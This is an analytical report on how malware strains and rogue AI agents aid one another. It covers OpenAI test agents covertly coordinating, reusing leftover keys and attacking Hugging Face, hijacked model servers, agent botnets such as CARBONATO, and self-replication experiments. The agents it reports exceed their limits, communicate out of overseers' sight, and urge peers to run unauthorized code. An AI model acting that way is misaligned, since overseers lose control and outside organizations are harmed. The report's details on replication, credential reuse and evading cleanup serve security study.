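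The board outlasted the agents that created it. METR found that another group discovered it after July 13 and copied a method for signing messages, which earlier agents had adopted after one accidentally posted under another's name. OpenAI does not say whether these were the agents that found the keys. If the July 19 agents learned about the keys from the board, another agent had meant to help them, even if it was no longer running, but if they came across forgotten working files, they were reusing them without any coordination.

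Either way, the two groups were connected, unlike Turla and Andromeda's operators. OpenAI had developed both and was testing them, and they used the same server. Another OpenAI agent was far more likely than an unrelated AI system to get a key left on that server.

The agents might also have become administrators on July 19 without the leftover key material. Earlier agents had done so twice, on June 26 and July 13, through different flaws. The key material clearly made it easier, but OpenAI's account doesn't show whether it was necessary.

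Unusual activity on the package server that day triggered the security alert that exposed the incident. On July 20 OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They later removed the package server from that research environment. Their cleanup two weeks earlier had erased the first board, but agents could still write to a shared server.

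### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI traces the cooperation partly to how it trains its models. Some of its agents learn to divide a task among several copies, using an official tool to communicate. Working together can earn a reward, which makes the model more likely to do it again. OpenAI believes agents carried the habit into situations where they didn't have the tool and weren't supposed to communicate.

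OpenAI reviewed past training records and found rare cases that showed how this could start. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself or to test whether it could write there. Another agent would find the note, conclude that others were present and try to work with them. The notes in these cases led to deliberate cooperation, but there is no evidence that the file of May 8 did.

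OpenAI also measured unauthorized communication during one of the training runs that helped produce the main model in the attack. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

OpenAI lists three other causes: training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended means, agents kept trying when a task seemed impossible, and they readily adopted one another's goals. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

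Training for collaboration is a plausible cause, and it would explain why agents set up two boards separately on the same day. But the evidence doesn't distinguish it from the other causes. During the same training, agents also increasingly explored systems they weren't supposed to touch, which would have led more of them to find each other's notes. OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model that had never learned to collaborate.

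The agents' similarity probably helped too. METR noticed that they often understood short, cryptic messages at once, and suggests this was because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, so most of the help passed between copies of one system, much as a Shai-Hulud infection used tokens that the same worm had stolen elsewhere. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents and the model that found the keys are better evidence of help between different systems, although OpenAI had trained those too.

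After the incident, OpenAI stopped using the main research model and locked away its files. It also paused some AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood investigated only part of this history. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which limited the period they could examine to June 26 through July 13. Nearly all the records they read were from July 7 or later. They did not examine how training had shaped the agents, the first notes in May, or the reuse of the keys on July 19. These events matter most for judging how accidental help begins, and the evidence for them comes only from OpenAI.

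The evidence about the July board is much stronger. OpenAI gave the researchers the board's messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning. To check whether anything important was missing, the researchers chose 100 messages at random and tried to identify the senders. They linked 99 to an agent in their data. Many individual records have gaps, however, so they estimate that the records contain slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

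Three people could not read that much material, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR says these agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and that the agents may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was. The total number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from the server's own records. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified each agent's actions.

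The researchers could not run the main research model themselves, so they could not test how it would behave with a different task or without a message board. METR took no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

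Neither organization has published the exact instructions that the agents received. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that companies can change ExploitGym's standard wording, and that OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. According to METR, agents were instructed to use only the flaw they had been assigned. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether something else in it encouraged the agents to keep looking for other ways to succeed.

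## AI agents running on hijacked model servers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for. An outsider attacking with an AI agent has to get a running model from somewhere. Most malware is a finished program that runs on whatever machine it infects, but an agent has to query its model before each step, and a capable model needs expensive hardware. The attacker can pay a company for access, but the bill grows with every step, and the company may close the account if it notices the misuse.

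Some attackers therefore use models that other people pay for. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots and most agents. People ran all the operations described below, and none involved an AI system that had escaped from its developers.

### Stolen keys and open servers

Many thieves take API keys, which programs use like passwords to send requests to commercial models. The provider bills the key's owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims who faced hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges. At some organizations the charges reached $1 million, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Typical losses are probably much smaller, since companies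 are more likely to call in investigators after a huge bill.

Other attackers look for model servers that anyone can use. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, doesn't require a password by default. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, as TechInformed explains, but owners can change that setting to reach it from elsewhere. If they don't add protection, strangers can use it too.

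SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for such servers for 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a core of 23,000, about 13 percent, produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the servers offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems.

The larger figure is a total for almost ten months, so fewer servers would have been open on any given day. The scans may have counted some servers twice if their addresses changed, and some servers may have been researchers' decoys. An open server also doesn't necessarily have a model good enough to plan a break-in. The core of 23,000 better indicates how many servers an attacker could expect to find again.

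Some botnet operators already look for these servers. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet that collects the addresses of Ollama and similar services and scans them first. XLab calls NadMesh autonomous, meaning that its scanning runs unattended, not that an AI agent directs it.

### What decoy servers recorded

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe 35,000 attack sessions on decoy model servers belonging to their company, Pillar Security. The sessions took place over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026.

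Some of this traffic came from an organized business. According to Techzine, one set of machines searched for open servers and another tested whether they worked. A marketplace called silver.inc then sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 percent below the usual price. It used bulletproof hosting in the Netherlands and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. This is an example of market supply, because buyers didn't need to know how to find a server or steal a key.

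Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several groups, so the total doesn't measure the marketplace's size. By the end of January, 60 percent of the attack traffic came from a separate operation that was looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases.

Most visitors to such decoys never use the model. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that Lenhard's company, Vectoral, ran for four weeks from late October. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6 percent of the addresses asked a model to write anything. Three-quarters of the requests just checked which models were available or whether the server was working. Vectoral sells fraud detection and has a reason to make the threat look large, so its report of such low use is more believable.

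Intruders who do use a hijacked model often want it for ordinary tasks. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy model server that was a tiny computer with 500 prepared answers. One visitor asked it to process technical documentation for a microprocessor, and another asked for an erotic novel.

### Three operators with hacking tools

Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators trying to use its decoys as the model behind more specialized software. All the requests it gives dates for came on March 19 and 20.

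| Software | What the operator sent | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Strix, an AI agent that tests systems for security weaknesses | A French auction site as the target, followed by repeated commands to retry | Zenity blocked it |
| HexStrike AI, which connects a model to more than 150 security tools | The whole set of tools, but no target | Setup only |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Instructions to analyze websites' code without raising ethical objections | Test messages only |

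The Strix instructions told the agent never to ask for permission and to keep going for at least 2,000 steps. It was set up to run unsupervised, but the repeated commands to retry suggest that someone was watching and stepping in. The other two operators were still checking that their setups worked. The operator using Codex accidentally revealed the name of a GitHub account, which led Zenity to the person probably responsible.

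None of the three completed an attack through the decoys, so Zenity's evidence shows what they attempted but not how well it works. On June 12, the cloud security company Sysdig saw another attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.

In the Zenity cases, the hacking software ran somewhere else and used the decoy only for the model's answers. The server kept no memory between requests, so with each one the software had to send the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far. An attacker who loses one server can therefore switch to another with a similar model, but also reveals the whole plan to whoever runs the server.

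### CARBONATO

In the CARBONATO botnet, by contrast, the agent software runs on the victims' machines and the model runs elsewhere. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown discovered the botnet in August 2026 because its operators had left their storage server open to the internet. The researchers copied 4.3 gigabytes of files in a day. The files date from October 2024 to August 2026 and also include fake cryptocurrency wallet apps, according to ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026).

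CARBONATO infects servers whose owners have left Docker's control interface open. It installs Hermes Agent, a free program for running AI agents, on each server. The operators left the program itself unchanged but replaced the file that describes the agent's role with 39 lines of their own. These lines instruct the agent to obey orders sent through Telegram, keep its access to the machine and collect credentials.

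When an operator of the Carbonato botnet sends a task, the Hermes agent passes it to a model, which writes the commands. The agent then runs them and sends back the results, according to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026). The botnet spreads without the agent's help, by scanning nearby networks every five minutes. The operators decide what to do with each machine, and clues such as language and time zone suggest they are in Costa Rica.

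The agent's instructions prioritize AI keys over other credentials. The operators could sell stolen keys or use them to run more agents without paying. Either is plausible, and the priority alone doesn't show which they intended.

### The agent that searches for more models

In the summer of 2026, someone sent an AI agent's complete instructions to a decoy run by Symantec, apparently mistaking it for a real model. Researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar published their analysis on October 21. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the agent was designed to search for exposed model servers and use their computing power. It was also meant to break into other systems, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners.

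An agent built this way could keep itself supplied with models. It would use a hijacked model to direct its search for more, and any AI keys among the stolen credentials would give it access to others. If it lost a server, it could find a replacement without its operators' help.

People set the agent's goals, wrote its instructions and gave it about 74 tools. They then planned to let it run on its own for up to 100,000 steps, in a mode they called "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. This would have given it much more freedom than CARBONATO's operators gave theirs. But it would still have been doing what they wanted, so it was not a rogue AI system in the sense used here.

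The decoy didn't run any of the agent's tools, so Symantec never saw the agent break into a system or recruit a model. The 100,000 steps are a limit in the agent's instructions, and there is no evidence that it came near that limit. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these came from all its visitors, not just the agent. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that most were checking what was there, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed files.

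More and Yenkar found nothing new in the individual techniques. They were more concerned that someone with little skill could give such an agent a goal and let it work out how to achieve it.

### Does one attacker's use help the next?

Attackers can easily share knowledge of where the open servers are, because public scanning services list them for anyone to see. In Kaspersky's account, one such service listed the decoy within three hours, and the first suspicious requests followed an hour later.

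Some people also share the servers they find. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy server that someone found and added to a collection of "free" models for other people to use. This saved a stranger the work of finding a server, but the stranger's coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent it details of the files on the stranger's computer.

Attackers who use the same server at once have to share its computing time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server can produce 100 words a second and an agent needs 300 words for each of 100,000 steps. The agent would finish in about three and a half days if it had the server to itself, but it would need about two weeks if three others were using the server just as heavily. Real servers can often handle several requests together more efficiently than one at a time, so the delay might be shorter.

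Hijacked model servers don't seem crowded at present. In Lenhard's figures, 5.8 percent of the requests were attempts to use the model, or about 63 a day for each decoy. Real servers may be busier, since some visitors test for decoys with riddles and presumably leave if the answers look wrong. Even so, an agent that took 100,000 steps and sent one request per step would send as many requests to the model as one of these decoys would receive in more than four years at that rate.

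The provider usually has plenty of computing power, so thieves using a stolen key are more likely to lose access because the owner notices than to run short of capacity. Sysdig once estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, a business can run up a $100,000 bill in minutes. A careful thief might use a key for months and then lose it because another thief overused it, just as a noisy cryptominer can get hidden malware removed. The owner of an Ollama server gets no bill from a model provider and so may take longer to notice, though the server will slow down and use more electricity.

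One visitor to an open server can also damage it for the others. Lenhard recorded 342 addresses that tried to tamper with the decoys' models or administrative functions. A stranger can delete models on a real Ollama server that has no password, and some of Lenhard's visitors tried to replace the model with another. Lenhard warns that whoever controls a model's answers could change the commands it gives to an agent and so take over the machine the agent runs on. That machine could belong to another attacker.

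## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nine cases differ most in whether anyone paid for the help. In the table below, the helper is whoever provided the access, service or opening, even by accident.

| Case | Form | What the helper provided | What the helper got | Dependence on that helper | When the helper was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk | Partnership | Access to infected machines | Money | Partial | Other loaders took Emotet's place |
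| Pay-per-install | Market supply | Installs on infected machines | A price per machine | Low, with many sellers | Similar campaigns soon used other loaders |
| Hosting and crypters | Market supply, sometimes partnership | Servers and disguised files | Fees | Low, with many sellers | Some customers moved to other hosts |
| Worms using backdoors | Uncoordinated reuse | Backdoors and a programming mistake | Nothing, and some worms lost machines | Total for Doomjuice and Dabber, but not for Nimda or WannaCry | Nimda kept spreading after Code Red II died out |
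| Web shells, leaked secrets and control servers | Mostly uncoordinated reuse | Access, passwords and stolen files | Nothing, and a risk of exposure | Varied | The FBI deleted web shells, but unpatched servers stayed open to attack |
| Kimwolf and IPIDEA | Between market supply and reuse | A route into home networks | Little, and damage to its business | Heavy during Kimwolf's fastest growth | Kimwolf's spread slowed "somewhat" |
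| Rival malware | Mostly the opposite of help | Machines to take over | Loss of the machine | Slight | The winner had the machine to itself, often briefly |
| OpenAI's test agents | Mostly unpaid cooperation, possibly some reuse | Methods, credentials and a signing key | Usually nothing | Unclear | Agents rebuilt their message board |
| Hijacked model servers | Market supply and uncoordinated reuse | Use of an AI model | Money for resellers, costs for owners | Low, with many servers | No measured case |

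Criminals who were paid to help other malware spread had a reason to continue, and others had a reason to offer the same service. So when police removed one supplier, its customers could usually find another.

Unpaid help mostly came from people who didn't know they were giving it or had stopped paying attention. Those who noticed strangers using an opening had reason to close it, as IPIDEA did. The main exception is OpenAI's agents, many of which knowingly helped others and asked for nothing back.

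Few programs depended completely on one helper, and Doomjuice and Dabber are the clearest examples of ones that did. Such programs may be more common than the table suggests, because small outbreaks are easy to miss.

The last column is the weakest evidence, because nobody knows what would have happened if the helper had stayed. Removal was also often incomplete. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed by July 6 that it had solved the problem of its agents' message board, but the agents had a new one two days later.

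### How many leftovers does a program need?

A simple model shows when one program's leftovers decide whether another can spread. Let R be the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans it up:

R = c[(1 − f)p0 + f p1]

Here c is the number of machines the program tries to infect, and f is the share of those that hold a usable leftover, such as an open backdoor. The chance of getting in is p0 without the leftover and p1 with it. The program spreads if R is above 1, because each round of infections is larger than the last, and dies out if R is below 1.

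Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected machine tries 20 others, with a 3 percent chance of getting in without a leftover and a 50 percent chance with one. Setting R to 1 and solving for f gives the share of machines that must have leftovers for the program to keep spreading:

f = (1/c − p0) / (p1 − p0) = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.5 − 0.03) ≈ 0.043

The table shows what happens if the program starts on 100 machines.

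| Share with leftovers (f) | R | Total machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 250 |
| 0.02 | 0.79 | About 470 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | About 4,200 |
| 0.10 | 1.54 | Keeps growing until targets run short |

Leftovers help the program spread even below the threshold. When 2 percent of machines have them, the program infects almost twice as many machines before dying out as it would without them. When 10 percent have them, about two-thirds of new infections come through the leftovers.

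Leftovers determine whether malware spreads only if c × p0 is below 1 and c × p1 is above 1. Code Red could spread without them. In July 2001, each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others an hour, so if owners had needed a day to clean a server, R would have been about 43. A backdoor could make such a worm faster but would hardly affect whether it spread.

### When leftovers block a program or disappear

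The same formula describes a lock-out if p1 is smaller than p0. Suppose a program again tries 20 machines and has an 8 percent chance of entering an ordinary one, but only a 1 percent chance if a rival is already there. Without a rival, R is 1.6. R falls to 1 when the rival holds about 43 percent of the machines, and above that share the program can't spread.

Leftovers also disappear as owners find them. In the first example, suppose 10 percent of machines start with a backdoor and owners remove a tenth of the remaining backdoors each week. R falls below 1 in the ninth week, when almost 40 percent of the backdoors are still there. Owners can stop this program from spreading without finding every backdoor, but other attackers can still use the ones that remain.

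A program may also remove the malware that let it in, as Deadhat did when it deleted Mydoom from the machines it entered. *Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms* (Tamimi, 2004) models a worm that can enter only machines infected with a first worm, which it then deletes. The first worm initially spreads almost as if it were alone. The second then catches up, takes over every machine the first had infected, and has no machines left to enter. If the second worm spreads no faster than the first, the first reaches nearly every vulnerable machine before this happens.

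### What published models add

The formula leaves out several things that mattered in the cases, including buyers. A pay-per-install customer can put a program on a thousand machines even if the program can't spread by itself. The formula also assumes that infected machines choose their targets blindly, so it doesn't apply to Ryuk, whose human operators selected victims one at a time.

A first infection may prompt a computer's owner to clean up. Song, Han and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Human Behavior in a Two-Worm Interaction Model*, found that this can make a worm that would otherwise help another spread hinder it instead. In their model, one worm switches off a computer's antivirus software and firewall, which makes the computer 1.5 times as easy for a second worm to infect. But owners notice and reinstall the system after about 24 hours on average.

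In one simulation, owners would have waited 40 hours to act if the first worm had not been present. The first worm made it easier for the second to get into machines but cut its time on them by 40 percent, so the second worm died out, although it could have survived by itself. In another simulation, owners would have waited only 33 hours without the first worm, so the second worm lost less time. It survived with the first worm's help but would have died out by itself. Song and colleagues did not test the model on real infections.

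The simple formula can include this effect. If owners clean machines with leftovers twice as fast, each of those machines tries 10 others instead of 20. With f at 0.1, R then drops from 1.54 to 1.04, so the program barely keeps spreading.

The formula also assumes that leftovers are scattered evenly. *Interacting epidemics and coinfection on contact networks* (Newman and Ferrario, 2013) models two diseases, the second of which can infect only people who have had the first. In one example, each person has three contacts on average, and someone with the second disease has a 40 percent chance of infecting any contact who has had the first. The formula gives R = 3 × 0.4 × f, where f is the share of people who have had the first disease, so that share would have to reach 83 percent before the second could spread.

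In Newman and Ferrario's equations, the figure is only about half. People who have had the first disease tend to be in contact with one another, since they caught it from one another, so the second disease reaches more of them than it would if they were scattered evenly. Something similar could happen with worms that target nearby addresses more often, as Nimda did. In their model, suppressing the first disease can stop the second. But this fails in a network where a few members have enormous numbers of contacts, because both diseases can then keep spreading at very low rates of transmission.

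Outbreaks can be more sudden if the help goes both ways. *Outbreaks of coinfections* (Chen, Ghanbarnejad and colleagues, 2013) models two diseases, where having had either one makes a person easier to infect with the other. If people become more than twice as easy to infect, two diseases that would each die out alone can cause an outbreak together, provided enough people are infected at the start. A tiny increase in infectiousness can then make the outbreak jump from almost nobody to a large part of the population, with little warning. Chen and colleagues mention malware as a possible application. Among the cases here, only Emotet and TrickBot clearly installed each other, and TrickBot seldom installed Emotet.

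Other researchers have modeled malware that removes its rivals. *Virus Propagation in Multiple Profile Networks* cites a proof that if two viruses can't share a machine, the stronger wipes out the weaker. No such winner emerged among Mirai's descendants during Griffioen's six-week study. The study may have been too short, but restarts also kept making devices available to infect again.

Welchia's attack on Blaster inspired Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's model in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions*. Their equations imply that a repairing worm needs a large head start to stop a harmful one from growing at all. If both scan equally fast and owners do nothing, the repairing worm must already be on more machines than the number still open to infection. *Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) found that the shape of the network also matters. In its simulations, a protective worm could almost eliminate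 a botnet when all devices were equally connected. When a few devices had most of the connections, more than 20 percent of devices stayed in the botnet even if the protective worm was very aggressive.

### What anyone has measured

The best measurements of f are for DoublePulsar, the backdoor that WannaCry looked for in 2017. Several companies scanned the internet for it in the weeks before WannaCry, but their results varied widely.

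SC Magazine reported that the security company Below0Day found the backdoor on 30,626 machines on April 18 and 56,586 three days later. The second figure was about 1.1 percent of the nearly 5.2 million machines the company considered vulnerable. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group found slightly more infections, between 62,000 and 65,000, but Threatpost's *NSA’s DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* gives his share as 3.1 percent, which implies about 2 million vulnerable machines. That smaller total explains most of the difference between the two percentages. A later scan by Tentler suggested a share of about 25 percent.

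The number of backdoors was also rising fast. Check Point Research (2017) reported that more than 400,000 computers had DoublePulsar before WannaCry struck, and that one or several attackers could have installed it. But even a large f would have made little difference to WannaCry, because it could break into computers without the backdoor.

For Kimwolf, the nearest equivalent to f is Synthient's figure of 67 percent for unprotected Android devices in IPIDEA's pool. An attacker trying random internet addresses would have found far fewer.

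Griffioen's *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things* estimated R for Mirai and its descendants at 1.0033 in early 2018, when about 27,200 devices became infected on an average day and about 26,800 were cleaned. R is always close to 1 when new infections and cleanups balance, so this estimate doesn't show how fast Mirai could spread among mostly clean devices. It also includes infections that the operators helped along. The paper concluded that the botnets would have died out without the operators' repeated help.

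The number of machines tried, c, depends on how fast the malware scans and how long it stays on a machine. Researchers can observe both; in Griffioen's data, routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) shows that researchers can also estimate how many machines are open to infection from the early growth of an outbreak. But they can't tell from the growth curve alone how many infections came through leftovers.

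None of these studies measured p0 and p1 separately for the same program, and their difference can't be calculated from lift. Researchers could measure both by setting up two groups of identical decoy machines, putting the backdoor on only one group, and comparing how often the program gets into each.

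## Could rogue AI systems help one another without coordinating?

Suppose two AI systems from different companies have escaped their developers' control. They have different goals and don't know about each other. One steals passwords from a hospital's network and leaves them in a file that anyone can read. Months later, the other finds the file and uses a password to reach a server it couldn't have entered otherwise. The first has helped the second by accident, much as Mydoom helped Deadhat.

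The full, stronger claim is that each of several rogue AI systems would spread faster or survive longer than it would if the others didn't exist. This doesn't require any two of them to help each other. If what A leaves behind helps B, what B leaves behind helps C, and what C leaves behind helps A, all three benefit.

The claim excludes collusion, in which systems know about each other and cooperate on purpose. It also excludes help between copies of one system, because copies usually have the same goals and habits. Most of the help among OpenAI's test agents was deliberate and passed between copies of one model, so it is excluded for both reasons.

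Rogue AI systems could also use the backdoors and stolen passwords that human criminals leave behind, which at present far outnumber those left by other rogue AI systems. An AI agent using a backdoor or stolen password therefore doesn't prove that rogue systems help one another. For that, other rogue systems would have to add enough to the existing supply to make a difference.

### Four ways it could happen

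The closest thing to an observed case occurred on July 19, when OpenAI agents became administrators of a package server by using key material that earlier agents had left there. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the later agents ran on an internal model from the same family as Astra, another OpenAI model. No public report describes AI agents using access left behind by another developer's agents.

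Unrelated AI systems are more likely to help one another by leaking credentials, because credentials work from almost anywhere. OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. They relayed traffic through one account, stored files in another and only read data in the other two. As far as is known, people had leaked those credentials, and nobody has yet seen an AI system use credentials that an unrelated system leaked.

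A single leak can be very valuable. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, had exposed keys to several highly privileged cloud accounts in a public GitHub repository. Any person or AI agent that found the keys could have tried to use them.

A rogue AI system with cryptocurrency could also rent a server from a bulletproof host or buy installs on infected machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models in simulation on a few of the necessary skills, such as opening a cloud account and faking a selfie and an identity document to pass a simple identity check. No rogue AI system is known to have bought from a criminal supplier. If several did, they would help one another mainly by keeping the supplier in business, which criminal customers already do.

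The fourth possibility is that many incidents at once overwhelm the people who clean them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response team can clean ten infected machines a week and takes them in order. If reports arrive at random and some jobs take much longer than others, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from report to cleanup, in weeks:

T = 1 / (10 − n)

Here n is the number of machines reported each week. With five reports a week, cleanup takes 1.4 days on average, and with nine it takes seven days. Suppose a rogue AI system copies itself from each infected machine to a new one every two days. With five reports a week, each infected machine infects 0.7 others on average before it is cleaned, so the system dies out, but with nine it infects 3.5, so the system spreads. The four extra reports could all be about other machines infected by unrelated systems.

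Real teams deal with the most dangerous infections first and can call in help, so the effect would probably be smaller. They do have plenty of work. In October, Sabin (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had gone beyond the limits of their tests. But nobody has shown that one AI system lasted longer because investigators were busy with another.

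### Can AI systems survive and spread by themselves?

Rogue AI systems could help one another only if several were running at the same time. In 2024 the research organization METR described the rogue replication threat model, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. At that time, no leading model could complete every step of this process.

Tests in 2025 mostly covered parts of the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which a fairly small open model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. In 15 of AISI's 20 task categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually succeeded within ten tries. AISI scored each skill separately and did not test whether a model could combine them.

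In 2026 three teams tested the whole sequence. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had models break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model there. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an AI-driven worm in an isolated network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic studied cheap household devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*).

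| Test | Task | Result | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Break into a server and install a model | 33% success for Qwen3.6-27B and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, not counting refusals | Known target with one simple weakness and no other defenses |
| Guan and colleagues | Spread for seven days among 33 Linux, Windows and household-type devices | Copies on 20.4 machines on average | Weaknesses planted in advance |
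| Zhou and Freeman | Spread among eight cloud computers set up like Android devices | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models couldn't finish | No password on the target machines |

AI systems have quickly become better at copying models to other machines. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81 percent of the time. Both copied an open model's files because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which could copy its own files, spread from one machine to three more across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough for household devices to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

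Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's software had started the AI programs, told them to spread and left the other machines unlocked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). His objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a forecast for well-defended networks. But many real TV boxes also accept commands without a password, as Kimwolf's operators found.

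None of the three experiments shows that an AI system would try to spread without instructions. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests up to 2025, although the models' success rate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. Air and colleagues cite another study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure and had access to a group of servers. Even without a desire to reproduce, a rogue agent might take over more computers to finish a difficult task. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

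AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies as models have got better at it. Anthropic's first policy listed replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, a 2024 version made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold back a release.

### Test agents on other people's systems

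In September 2026, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had left traces in more places than the company had disclosed, using more than ten other websites for unauthorized communication. Reuters said this did not amount to hacking.

Later findings were more serious. On October 1, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing. The research groups Transluce and Corridor also found agents targeting government websites, including American and Canadian ones. According to Sabin, agents in these incidents used stolen logins and exposed keys, as human hackers do, although many only visited public databases. One agent was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it couldn't get them, it started testing the website for security flaws.

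The hacks make accidental help between unrelated systems more plausible, although Jack Cable, a co-founder of Corridor, called them "quite limited, quite rudimentary". Agents from any company can read a note on a public website or try an exposed key, whereas only OpenAI's agents were likely to find what other agents had left on its package server. There is no evidence so far that another company's agents used any of these traces.

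### Amodei's warning of an AI botnet

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could gain lasting control of the whole internet by turning its computers into a botnet, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, he had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

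In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. The warning may well benefit Anthropic, but that doesn't make it wrong. Security experts raised more specific objections in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). Amodei was writing about agents that cooperate, but the objections also apply to unconnected systems, because an AI system that can't keep control of many machines won't leave much for others to use.

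Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said the internet runs on too many different networks and technologies for anything to take it all over. Her argument is convincing against a takeover of the whole internet, but less reassuring about a botnet of, say, a million machines. Variety protects against ordinary worms because each carries a fixed set of attacks, but Guan and colleagues' worm generated a different attack for each machine. It reached about 62 percent of a mixed network and exploited three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. In a separate part of Anthropic's tests, a small model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. However, the worm was tested on 33 machines with planted weaknesses, so the results are a poor guide to how many real machines it could enter.

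Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas AI agents need expensive computing. Attackers can shift that cost to their victims by stealing computing power, as people who hijack model servers already do. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on infected machines with graphics processors, the chips that AI models usually need, and let weaker machines send requests to it.

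The computing power an AI can steal is still limited. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spreading on the real internet is probably finding suitable machines with graphics processors that an AI can break into. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Smaller models reduce both problems. Anthropic's researchers split a small model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, where it ran, but slowly.

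They estimate that AI software of this kind would need days to double in number. If it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, it could spread from one device to a million in two months. Owners and internet companies would have much of that time to respond, whereas WannaCry spread around the world within days. An AI botnet is still possible, but its computing requirements limit how large it can get and how fast it can grow.

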